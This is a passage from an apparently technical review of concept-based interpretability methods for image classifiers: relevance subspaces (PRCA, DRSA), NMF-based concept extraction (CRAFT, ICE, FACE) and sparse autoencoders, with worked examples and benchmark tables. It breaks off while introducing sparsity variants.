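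Maximising this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the length of $u$ gives $\Sigma u = \lambda u$. The solution is therefore the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue, and its relevance is $\lambda/2$. For $d$ directions, the method takes the top $d$ eigenvectors. If $c$ equals $a$, it reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean.

In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 2\pm\sqrt{40}.$$

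The best direction is about $(0.58, 0.81)$, halfway between the directions of $a$ and $c$, and has a relevance of 4.16. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −2.16. The best direction alone therefore has more than twice the relevance of the whole layer, because it leaves out the negative part.

Real networks gave similar results. On a version of VGG16, the best direction had an average LRP relevance of 13.63, compared with 11.47 for all 512 units together. The best PCA direction had only 1.81. A random direction had 0.02, as expected if 11.47 were split equally among 512 directions.

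Chormai and colleagues suggest that the rest of the layer contains inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap. In the example, however, the −2.16 left in the rest of the layer does not correspond to any inhibition in the network. The network's output does not depend on the first unit, but the most relevant direction still gives that unit a weight of 0.58 because its activation is high. The most relevant direction can therefore differ from the one the network uses.

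### Dividing the evidence among several subspaces

PRCA separates the most relevant part of a layer from the remainder. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) instead divides the whole layer into several subspaces that should each contribute in a different way. It maximises

$$\mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\;\mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\big[\max(0, R_{k,n})\big], \qquad \mathbb{M}^{p}(t) = \Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

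where $R_{k,n}$ is the relevance of subspace $k$ for activation vector $n$. The inner mean, with $p = 2$, gives extra weight to high values and so acts as a soft maximum over examples. It rewards a subspace for being very relevant to some examples instead of moderately relevant to all. The outer mean, with $p = 0.5$, acts as a soft minimum over subspaces and penalises solutions in which one subspace takes everything.

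Suppose two subspaces share the relevance of two activation vectors, each with a total of 4.

| Division | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Soft maxima | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subspace specialises | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83, 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Both share equally | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| One takes everything | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1.00 |

With $p = 2$ for both means, the first and last divisions would score the same.

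No formula gives the best $U$ directly, so DRSA starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between a gradient ascent step and a correction that makes the columns perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues run this three times and keep the result with the highest objective value. They use 10,000 activation vectors per class, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. The "examples" in the soft maximum are therefore positions within images, so a subspace can specialise in one part of an object.

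DRSA is closely related to independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a rotation whose directions have values as far from normally distributed as possible. The two methods are the same if $c$ equals $a$, the activations are whitened, each subspace has one dimension, and both means use $p = 2$. ICA can often separate two factors that PCA would leave mixed. But it can't separate size and colour in the earlier example, because they are normally distributed and every rotation of them is equally normal.

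### Testing heatmaps by removing patches

Chormai and colleagues test the heatmaps with patch-flipping. They divide an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and remove them in order of relevance, first one patch, then four, then nine and so on, while an inpainting algorithm fills the gaps. If the heatmap has found the right evidence, the logit $f$ should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve,

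$$\mathrm{AUPC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\,\frac{f(x^{(\tau-1)})+f(x^{(\tau)})}{2}\right],$$

where $x^{(\tau)}$ is the image after step $\tau$, $w(\tau)$ is the share of patches removed in that step, and negative logits count as 0. Suppose a logit starts at 10 and three steps each remove a third of the image. If it falls to 4, 1 and 0, the score is 3.3. If it falls to 8, 5 and 0, the score is 6. Lower is better.

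To test several heatmaps at once, Chormai and colleagues rank the patches separately for each heatmap and remove the top patches of all the rankings together. With four heatmaps, the first step removes only one patch if they all share the same top patch, and four if their top patches all differ. Subspaces therefore score better on this extended test when their heatmaps highlight different regions that all matter to the logit.

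The tests covered 50 ImageNet classes and seven Places365 classes. Chormai and colleagues used two separately trained versions of VGG16, here called TV and ND, the newer NFNet-F0 classifier, and a ResNet18 for Places. Besides LRP, they used approximate Shapley values, which average how much adding a feature to different subsets of the other features changes the output. Both methods had done better than Integrated Gradients in an earlier patch-flipping test.

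The table gives the AUPC when only one direction remains. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each network's logits have a different scale.

| Network and attribution | Whole layer | PRCA | PCA | Most relevant unit | Random direction | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, LRP | 5.97 | 5.36 | 7.92 | 7.67 | 9.28 | ±0.30 |
| VGG16-ND, LRP | 4.98 | 4.91 | 6.45 | 6.81 | 8.22 | ±0.28 |
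| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.84 | 6.64 | 4.55 | 5.46 | ±0.10 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley | 5.30 | 5.75 | 6.07 | 7.30 | 8.82 | ±0.29 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley | 4.98 | 5.56 | 5.85 | 6.93 | 8.06 | ±0.27 |
| ResNet18 on Places, LRP | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.89 | 3.98 | 4.81 | ±0.42 |

PRCA had the best score of any single direction in all six settings. On NFNet, PCA did worse than a random direction, and its top direction had an average relevance of −2.22, so high variance can be a very poor guide to relevance. But with Shapley values and on Places, PRCA's margins over PCA were smaller than or close to the error bars. The bars may overstate the uncertainty about these differences, since every method was tested on the same classes.

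A direction with more relevance doesn't necessarily give a better heatmap. One PRCA direction carried more relevance than the whole layer in all six settings, but it gave better heatmaps only on the two VGG16 networks with LRP, and the difference on VGG16-ND is negligible. On VGG16-TV with Shapley values, its relevance was 44.69, compared with 17.22 for the whole layer, but its heatmaps were worse.

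For DRSA, Chormai and colleagues used four subspaces of equal size. They mainly compared it with DSA, the same method but with the activation vector in place of the context vector, which means it ignores how the network responds. They also compared DRSA with concepts from human labels. For VGG16, these were groups of units that Network Dissection gives the same label. For Places, they were directions from Interpretable Basis Decomposition.

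| Network and attribution | Single heatmap | DRSA | DSA | Labelled concepts | Random subspaces | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, LRP | 5.97 | 2.81 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.07 | ±0.20 |
| VGG16-ND, LRP | 4.98 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 3.03 | 3.47 | ±0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 1.96 | 1.96 | – | 3.39 | ±0.08 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley | 5.54 | 2.52 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 2.96 | ±0.25 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley | 5.20 | 2.45 | 2.64 | 3.03 | 2.78 | ±0.21 |
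| ResNet18 on Places, LRP | 3.60 | 2.16 | 2.40 | 2.57 | 3.23 | ±0.40 |

Part of the large improvement over a single heatmap comes from the test itself. On VGG16-TV, random subspaces achieved 60% of DRSA's improvement with LRP and 85% with Shapley values. The comparison with DSA is more informative, and DRSA's lead there is modest, at 0.19 to 0.39 on VGG16 and 0.24 on Places, where the error bar reaches 0.40. The two methods tied on NFNet. The Shapley results come from only ten images per class.

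The comparison with Network Dissection is not quite fair, because its groups can contain just a few units, while the four random subspaces together cover the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues also dropped Network Dissection's usual threshold, so every unit received a label even if the match was poor.

### A watermark and six kinds of butterfly

Many training images for the ImageNet class "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters, and VGG16-TV learned to rely on it. When Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to this class, the heatmap of the fourth subspace highlighted the watermark. They then labelled another 100 training images by hand, 42 of which had the watermark. The subspace's relevance separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.909. The best result from SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps, was 0.842.

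They also used the subspace to correct the classifier. When the subspace's relevance exceeded its average for cartons, they subtracted the excess from the carton logit. Subtracting all of the relevance would also have removed contributions unrelated to the watermark. The test used cartons and four classes that VGG16-TV often confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction regained 3.6 percentage points, and retraining the last layer on images with artificial watermarks regained 4.8. DRSA needed no such images, but a person still had to look at the heatmaps and recognise the watermark.

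Chormai and colleagues used NFNet-F0 to learn eight subspaces from 125 images of each of six ImageNet butterfly classes. They matched a subspace to a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance in that class exceeded the 85th percentile of its relevance across all six classes. A subspace can pass this test even if it matters in only some images of a class, but it would fail if its relevance had the same distribution in every class.

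This gave ten matches. Six subspaces matched one class each, and two matched two classes each. The subspace for yellow surfaces matched both ringlet and sulphur butterflies, and the one for a texture of white dots matched both monarchs and admirals. Monarchs also had a subspace for their orange and black wings. Because all six classes share the same subspaces, one can compare their concepts directly, which was not possible with a separate XNN for each bird.

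In a smaller experiment, Chormai and colleagues changed pictures of Tibetan terriers almost invisibly so that their heatmaps resembled those of unrelated images. The part of the heatmap that came from the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the target. As more directions were included, the heatmap became more like the target. This suggests the first direction is relatively resistant to manipulation, although the test covered only one class and one layer.

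### When concepts share a region

The patch-flipping test treats disentanglement as spatial separation. So does the separability score, which Chormai and colleagues used as an additional check. If $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of patch $p$ through subspace $k$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk}\Big].$$

Two subspaces with relevances of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ over two patches score 4, while two subspaces that both have relevances of $(2, 2)$ score 0. On NFNet, where DRSA and DSA had tied in patch-flipping, DRSA scored 1.94 and DSA scored 1.13, with an error of at most 0.11.

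Both scores are too low when two distinct concepts occupy the same place, such as the white dots and the orange and black pattern on a monarch's wings. They can also be too high, since different regions may show the same concept. DRSA improved most over the single heatmap for "zebra", where it found subspaces for the body, the legs, the upper part of the body and other features. These occupy different regions, but a person might call most of them "stripes".

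Music is a harder test because its sounds overlap in time. In the master's thesis *Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, supervised by two of DRSA's inventors, Müller and Montavon, Harck (2024) applied the method to a classifier of ten musical genres. The classifier's input was a spectrogram, which shows a sound's frequencies over time, so DRSA might have only divided it into frequency bands. To check this, Harck decomposed the explanations for each genre with the subspaces of all ten. The accompanying page *Evaluation of Findings* reports that a genre's own subspaces consistently separated its explanations best. For example, a hip-hop subspace for the kick drum failed to pick out the low frequencies in jazz. For rock, DRSA improved little on a single heatmap, which the page links to known labelling errors in the dataset. Another page, *Explanations on Synthetic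 Data*, applies DRSA to sounds built from known components, so that listeners can compare each extracted part with the original components.

### The number and size of the subspaces

The user has to choose the number of subspaces in advance. Chormai and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces on VGG16, and DRSA beat DSA in most cases, but this doesn't show how many concepts a class has. With too few subspaces, unrelated concepts have to share one, and with too many, the soft minimum favors splitting one concept so that every subspace has some relevance.

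An explanation with four subspaces is sparse only in its number of parts. In VGG16's layer of 512 units, each subspace has 128 dimensions, so it can contain many different patterns. The subspaces must also be perpendicular. As in concept whitening, this causes difficulty when the directions for two concepts, such as airplanes and sky, are not perpendicular.

A newer method also uses multidimensional subspaces but doesn't require all of them on every input. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) describes an autoencoder from Goodfire that represents a concept as a block of directions, so one block can cover a continuous range of variations. Training penalises the number of active blocks rather than active directions.

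PRCA and DRSA also need access to the network's internals, so they can't explain a model when only its outputs are available. With LRP, they need access to every layer and suitable propagation rules for each type of layer. Chormai and colleagues had to write seven sets of rules for NFNet. Training DRSA took about ten minutes per class for a layer with 512 units and an hour for one with 1,536. Explaining an image takes one attribution pass for each subspace.

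### Relevance compared with variance

A later paper, *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), also tests whether relevance is a better guide than variance. It trains small image classifiers to imitate large ones on a few classes. At each of several layers, the small network has to match only the part of the large network's activations that lies in a PRCA subspace.

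They revised PRCA for this purpose, so that it maximises the gap between the network's top two classes instead of one class's logit and subtracts the mean from the activations. If the first unit in the example above were 3 on every image, subtracting the mean would set it to 0, and it could no longer influence the chosen direction. Two further terms favour directions in which the activations or the context vectors are large.

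The table shows the small networks' accuracy with three choices of subspace, averaged over three training runs.

| Classes to distinguish | PRCA | PCA | Random | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94.7% | 94.3% | 94.6% | ±0.5 |
| Insects | 85.3% | 84.9% | 84.2% | ±0.7 |
| People | 60.9% | 59.3% | 57.7% | ±1.9 |
| Wading birds | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% | ±0.5 |
| Trucks | 89.1% | 88.9% | 86.3% | ±1.5 |
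| Domestic cats | 73.1% | 75.1% | 71.7% | ±1.3 |

PRCA beat PCA on five of the six tasks, but never by more than the standard error, and PCA was 2 points better on cats. The gap is much smaller than in the tests with one direction, probably because a subspace with many dimensions is likely to include most of the relevant directions even when it is chosen by variance. Choosing directions by relevance therefore seems most useful for explanations with very few directions.

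## CRAFT: factorizing activations into non-negative parts

CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, looks for concepts in a trained image classifier without labels, as DRSA does. Its concept directions can be at any angle to one another, but no concept can be present in a negative amount. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that the classifier ResNet50 misclassified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow from a driveway.

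### Codes times directions

Suppose the activation vectors of $n$ images form the rows of a matrix $A$. Factorization approximates $A$ by a product $UV^{\top}$, where each row of $U$ is the code of one image and each column of $V$ is a concept direction. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\0&1&1\\2&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

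The first image contains only the first concept, with strength 2. The second image contains only the second concept, and the third image contains both.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that several methods solve this same problem. All of them minimise the squared error $\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2$, and they differ only in the constraints they place on $U$ and $V$. With two concepts, the three classical methods give these results for the example:

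| Method | Constraint | Codes of the three images | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each image has exactly one concept, with strength 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 |
| PCA, without subtracting the mean | Directions are perpendicular and have length 1 | (2.73, −0.73), (1, 1), (3.73, 0.27) | 0 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No negative numbers in codes or directions | (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) | 0 |

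K-means puts the third image in the same cluster as the first, so the third image loses the second concept. PCA rebuilds the matrix perfectly, but its first direction, (0.58, 0.79, 0.21), mixes the two concepts, and every image needs both directions. Sparse autoencoders also fit this scheme. They compute the codes with a neural network and limit how many entries can be non-zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes it as well established that current methods for recovering concepts are forms of sparse coding.

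### Why non-negative parts are sparse

NMF only adds non-negative amounts, so one direction can't cancel another. The third unit is 0 in the first image, so the coefficient of any direction with a positive third entry must be 0 for that image. Many classifiers set negative activations to 0, which produces many zeros that can rule out concepts in this way. PCA doesn't have this restriction because it can use one direction to subtract the excess from another.

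The same restriction favours directions for parts over directions for whole objects. A direction for an entire bird would add a tail to a photograph that shows only the head, but separate directions for head and tail can rebuild both that photograph and one of the whole bird.

Non-negativity can also remove the ambiguity in the XNN, whose loss could not distinguish two concepts from their sum and difference. In this example, the concepts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have the sum (1, 2, 1) and the difference (1, 0, −1), and NMF excludes the difference because it has a negative entry. Apart from scale, the two concepts are the only pair of non-negative directions that rebuild the matrix exactly.

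That uniqueness depends on having images that contain only one of the concepts. If the data consisted of (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), which contain the concepts in the proportions 2:1 and 1:2, those two vectors could also serve as the directions. NMF could then return either this pair or the purer one.

### From ACE and ICE to CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, clusters their activation vectors with K-means and discards outliers. It ranks the clusters by their TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their activations move slightly towards the concept. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. In groups of six segments, people found the one that didn't belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But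 ACE has to resize each segment and fill in the area around it, which can introduce artefacts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presented ICE, which instead applies NMF to the activation vectors at every position of whole images. ICE can also multiply the codes and directions back together to measure how much of the prediction the concepts preserve.

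### How CRAFT works

CRAFT starts from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because selecting only correct predictions could hide the network's biases. It cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Modern classifiers are trained on many crops, so these should cause fewer artefacts than ACE's segments. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorizes the resulting matrix into 25 concepts. For "chain saw", the crops with the highest coefficients suggested concepts such as the engine, the blade, a human head, jeans and a tree trunk.

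For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and looks for the non-negative code that best rebuilds the activation vector.

Some concepts remain hard to understand because late layers merge different things that belong to the same class. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients, computes their activations at an earlier layer and factorizes those activations. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and one can repeat the step.

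#### Importance by Sobol indices

To measure how much each concept matters to the decision, CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and observes how the logit $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when everything except concept $i$ is fixed.

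In the flicker example, dots contributed 6 to the logit and the red patch contributed 4. With random multipliers the logit is $6M_1+4M_2$, and the Sobol indices are $36/52=0.69$ for dots and $16/52=0.31$ for the red patch. Because the indices depend on squared contributions, they overstate the stronger concept's share. They also ignore the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 4 would have the same index as one that raised it by 4.

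Their advantage is that they include interactions. If the logit were $M_1M_2$, each concept would have an index of 0.57. The two indices sum to more than 1 because both concepts get credit for their joint effect.

#### Heatmaps through the factorization

To show where a concept appears, CRAFT computes how the concept's coefficient changes with each pixel. This is difficult because the coefficients are the solution of an optimization problem, not the output of a simple formula, so CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. The best coefficients satisfy a set of equations, and when the activations change slightly, the coefficients have to change so that the equations still hold. Solving for that change gives the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the activations.

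For the third image in the example, where both concepts are present, the slopes of the two coefficients with respect to the three units are

$$\tfrac13(2,\,1,\,-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac13(-1,\,1,\,2).$$

Raising the first unit by 0.3 therefore raises the first concept's coefficient by 0.2 and lowers the second's by 0.1. CRAFT combines these slopes with the network's gradients to compute how each coefficient changes with the input pixels, so existing heatmap methods, such as Grad-CAM, can produce a heatmap for each concept.

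### What helped people and what did not

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
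|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Saliency heatmap | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On the husky task, CRAFT helped people predict a biased classifier's decisions much better. Its utility score, which is people's accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without them, was 1.53, compared with 1.15 for ACE. On leaves, CRAFT's utility was 1.15, but people using it were only about one percentage point more accurate than people using a simple saliency heatmap. On foxes, a task meant to test whether people can understand complex failures, its utility was 0.87. People with CRAFT's explanations did little better than guessing and worse than people with none. No explanation method clearly helped on this task.

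CRAFT and ACE each had between 22 and 32 participants per task. The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation seem to come from an earlier benchmark with different participants, so small differences are not reliable.

A separate study with 73 participants tested the recursive step. Participants had to find the one crop in five that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, which was not a significant difference. Non-experts did significantly better with sub-concepts, at 67.0% compared with 61.1%. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four. These results suggest that the sub-concepts are more coherent, but they don't show that the network uses them separately.

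### Comparing ways to extract concepts

In the 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues applied PCA, K-means and NMF to the last hidden layer of three classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Criterion | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of zeros in the codes (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
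| Change in directions between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a rebuilt vector to the nearest real one (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last criterion is whether the rebuilt activations resemble ones the network produces. PCA does worst, perhaps because it can produce negative activations in a layer that never has them.

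Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts are much sparser and more stable. But on ResNet50, K-means matches or beats NMF on every measure except reconstruction. The case for NMF therefore depends on how much one values a code that can contain several concepts at once.

People find NMF's concepts much easier to recognise than PCA's. Zhang and colleagues asked 157 participants to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

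| Network and data | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than K-means only on Inception-V3. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, participants who saw PCA's concepts were about as confident as those who saw NMF's, but were right only half as often. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind and K-means last.

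### Concept deletion and insertion

Concept deletion works like patch-flipping but removes concepts from the code instead of patches from the image. It sets concepts to 0 one at a time, starting with the most important, and again measures the area under the logit curve, where lower is better. Concept insertion starts from a code of zeros and restores the most important concepts first, so a higher area is better.

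In the flicker photograph, the dots contribute 6 to the logit and the red patch contributes 4. Deleting the dots first lowers the logit from 10 to 4 and then to 0, which gives an area of 4.5. Deleting the red patch first lowers it from 10 to 6 and then to 0, which gives an area of 5.5. Ranking the dots first is better because its deletion area is smaller. For insertion, the same ranking gives 5.5 and the reverse ranking gives 4.5.

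CRAFT's Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV scores did on both tests, and they also did so for concepts from PCA and two other factorization methods. The tests used 100,000 ImageNet images.

At the last hidden layer, no such comparison is necessary. With read-out weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the logit of the rebuilt activation is

$$y=\sum_i u_i\,(v_i^{\top}w)+b,$$

so concept $i$ contributes exactly $u_i(v_i^{\top}w)$. Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts by this product gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Integrated Gradients does this, as do multiplying the gradient by the coefficient, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages the logit over random masks.

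The gradient alone does not measure a concept's contribution, because it ignores how strongly the concept is present. In the flicker photograph, the slopes are 2 for dots and 4 for red, so ranking by gradient puts the red patch first even though the dots contribute more. Sobol indices give the right order here, but they can fail when contributions have different signs.

The proof concerns only the order of the concepts, so it holds even for concepts that nobody can recognise. It also applies to the reconstructed activation, which can differ from the real one.

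Fel and colleagues also used these contributions to group images by their most important concept. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images, and an orange with a similar texture fooled the network. The network was right on only 40% of the images where the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, a difference that an average over the whole class would have hidden.

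### When the rebuilt activation changes the decision

NMF minimises the error in the activations regardless of how much each unit matters to the decision. An error of only 0.1 in a unit with a read-out weight of 30 changes the logit by 3.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, show that such errors can be serious. They took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct with CRAFT's concepts. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the network's class probabilities $p$:

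$$\tfrac12\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UV^{\top})\big).$$

The table shows results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. Bhusal and colleagues measure accuracy instead of the logit, and they compute the deletion score as the area above the curve, so higher scores are better for both deletion and insertion.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in probabilities (KL) | Insertion | Deletion |
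|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE had the lowest reconstruction error but changed the probabilities most, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to faithfulness. FACE preserved the probabilities slightly better than CRAFT on this network, and the gap was larger on MobileNetV2 (0.221 for FACE, 0.400 for CRAFT).

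The two methods sometimes give different explanations. For "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. If FACE's explanation is correct, CRAFT's is more plausible but less faithful. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and the added penalty could make them harder to recognise.

### One dictionary for each class

CRAFT, ICE and FACE all learn separate concepts for each class, so they share the XNN's problem that concepts have no common meaning across classes. With 25 concepts per class, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have 25,000 concepts. Together these form an overcomplete dictionary, built from a separate factorization for each class.

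The user has to choose the number of concepts, as with DRSA's subspaces. In the example with three images, a third concept would let NMF use (2, 3, 1) as its own direction without loss of accuracy, even though it is a combination of two existing concepts. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts and found that insertion and deletion scores improved little beyond 25. This supports the usual choice of 25, at least for preserving predictions.

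Even with the right number of parts, finding the best factorization is computationally intractable in general, so CRAFT uses an approximate solution that may not be unique. But Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs.

Ordinary NMF requires non-negative activations, but many newer networks also produce negative ones. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) therefore used modified versions of NMF on four large vision models, and found that sparse autoencoders balanced reconstruction and sparsity better. NMF also has to store a code for every training example. In an experiment for *DUNE* (2026), one variant could use only 400,000 tokens before it filled the GPU's memory.

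NMF may still have an advantage for explaining a classifier to people. *ConSim* (2025) gave language models concept explanations of text classifiers and measured how well the language models predicted the classifiers' decisions. NMF appeared to be the most interpretable method, and sparse autoencoders also did well. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, points out that a language model may be able to predict the decision without using the explanation.

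*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids factorization. It starts from a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. The concepts therefore come with names, but the method can't find one that is missing from the list, such as the ski pants in the shovel example. It also estimates each concept's importance after the fact, by hiding the regions where the concept appears and measuring how much the class probability falls. A network that computes its logits from its concepts doesn't need this estimate, because the contributions are exact by construction.

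## Sparse autoencoders: many concepts, few active at once

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary for a whole layer, so all classes share the same concepts, whereas CRAFT learns a separate set for each class. The dictionary can have thousands of concepts, but often only a few dozen are active for any one activation vector.

The method became popular through work on language models. Researchers applied it to small models in 2023 and to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that many researchers hoped to list every feature a model uses. That hope assumes there is one correct list and that an SAE will find it.

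### More concepts than dimensions

Concept whitening and DRSA require perpendicular directions, so in a layer with 768 units they can separate at most 768 concepts. A network may need many more. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) compares such a network to a compressed version of a much larger one in which every unit represents a single concept.

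High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that the number of concepts that fit with little interference can grow exponentially with the dimension.

This only works if few concepts are active at once. Measuring one concept along its direction also picks up a little of every other active concept. With five others active at strength 1, the error is typically about 0.08. With 500 others active, it is about 0.8, almost as large as the strength of the concept being measured.

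Overlapping directions also make the code ambiguous. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The code $(2,0,0)$ gives the activation vector $(2,0)$. So does $(3,1,1)$, because the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing. Infinitely many codes therefore fit the same activation. The sparsity criterion selects $(2,0,0)$, which has one active concept instead of three. This choice relies on an assumption about how the network combines concepts, since both codes give the same activation.

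### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE turns the activation vector $a$ into a code $u$ and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat a$:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=Vu+b',\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i u_i.$$

ReLU sets negative values to 0. The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the concept directions, and $b$ and $b'$ are constants. The last term of the loss is the L1 penalty, which keeps the coefficients small and many of them at 0. Each direction has length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving the coefficients and doubling the directions.

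Suppose the encoder in the example takes the dot product of $a$ with each direction. For $a=(2,0)$ it computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the correct code $(2,0,0)$. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the encoder returns $(0.5,0.5,0)$. It finds the right concepts but at half their strength, because the two directions partly cancel. No other choice of weights would be right for every input, because the correct formula for the first coefficient depends on which other concept is present, and a single linear layer with a ReLU uses the same formula for that coefficient whichever concept is present.

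### Five ways to keep a code sparse

The L1 penalty makes codes sparse but also shrinks the coefficients that remain. If a single concept has a true strength of 2 and the SAE gives it coefficient $u$, the loss is $(2-u)^2+\lambda u$, which is lowest at $u=2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the coefficient is 1.75.

Other variants avoid this by selecting coefficients directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest in each code. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so each input has $k$ active concepts on average. JumpReLU keeps a coefficient unchanged if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that concept. The table shows each rule applied to the same encoder outputs for two images, one simple and one crowded.

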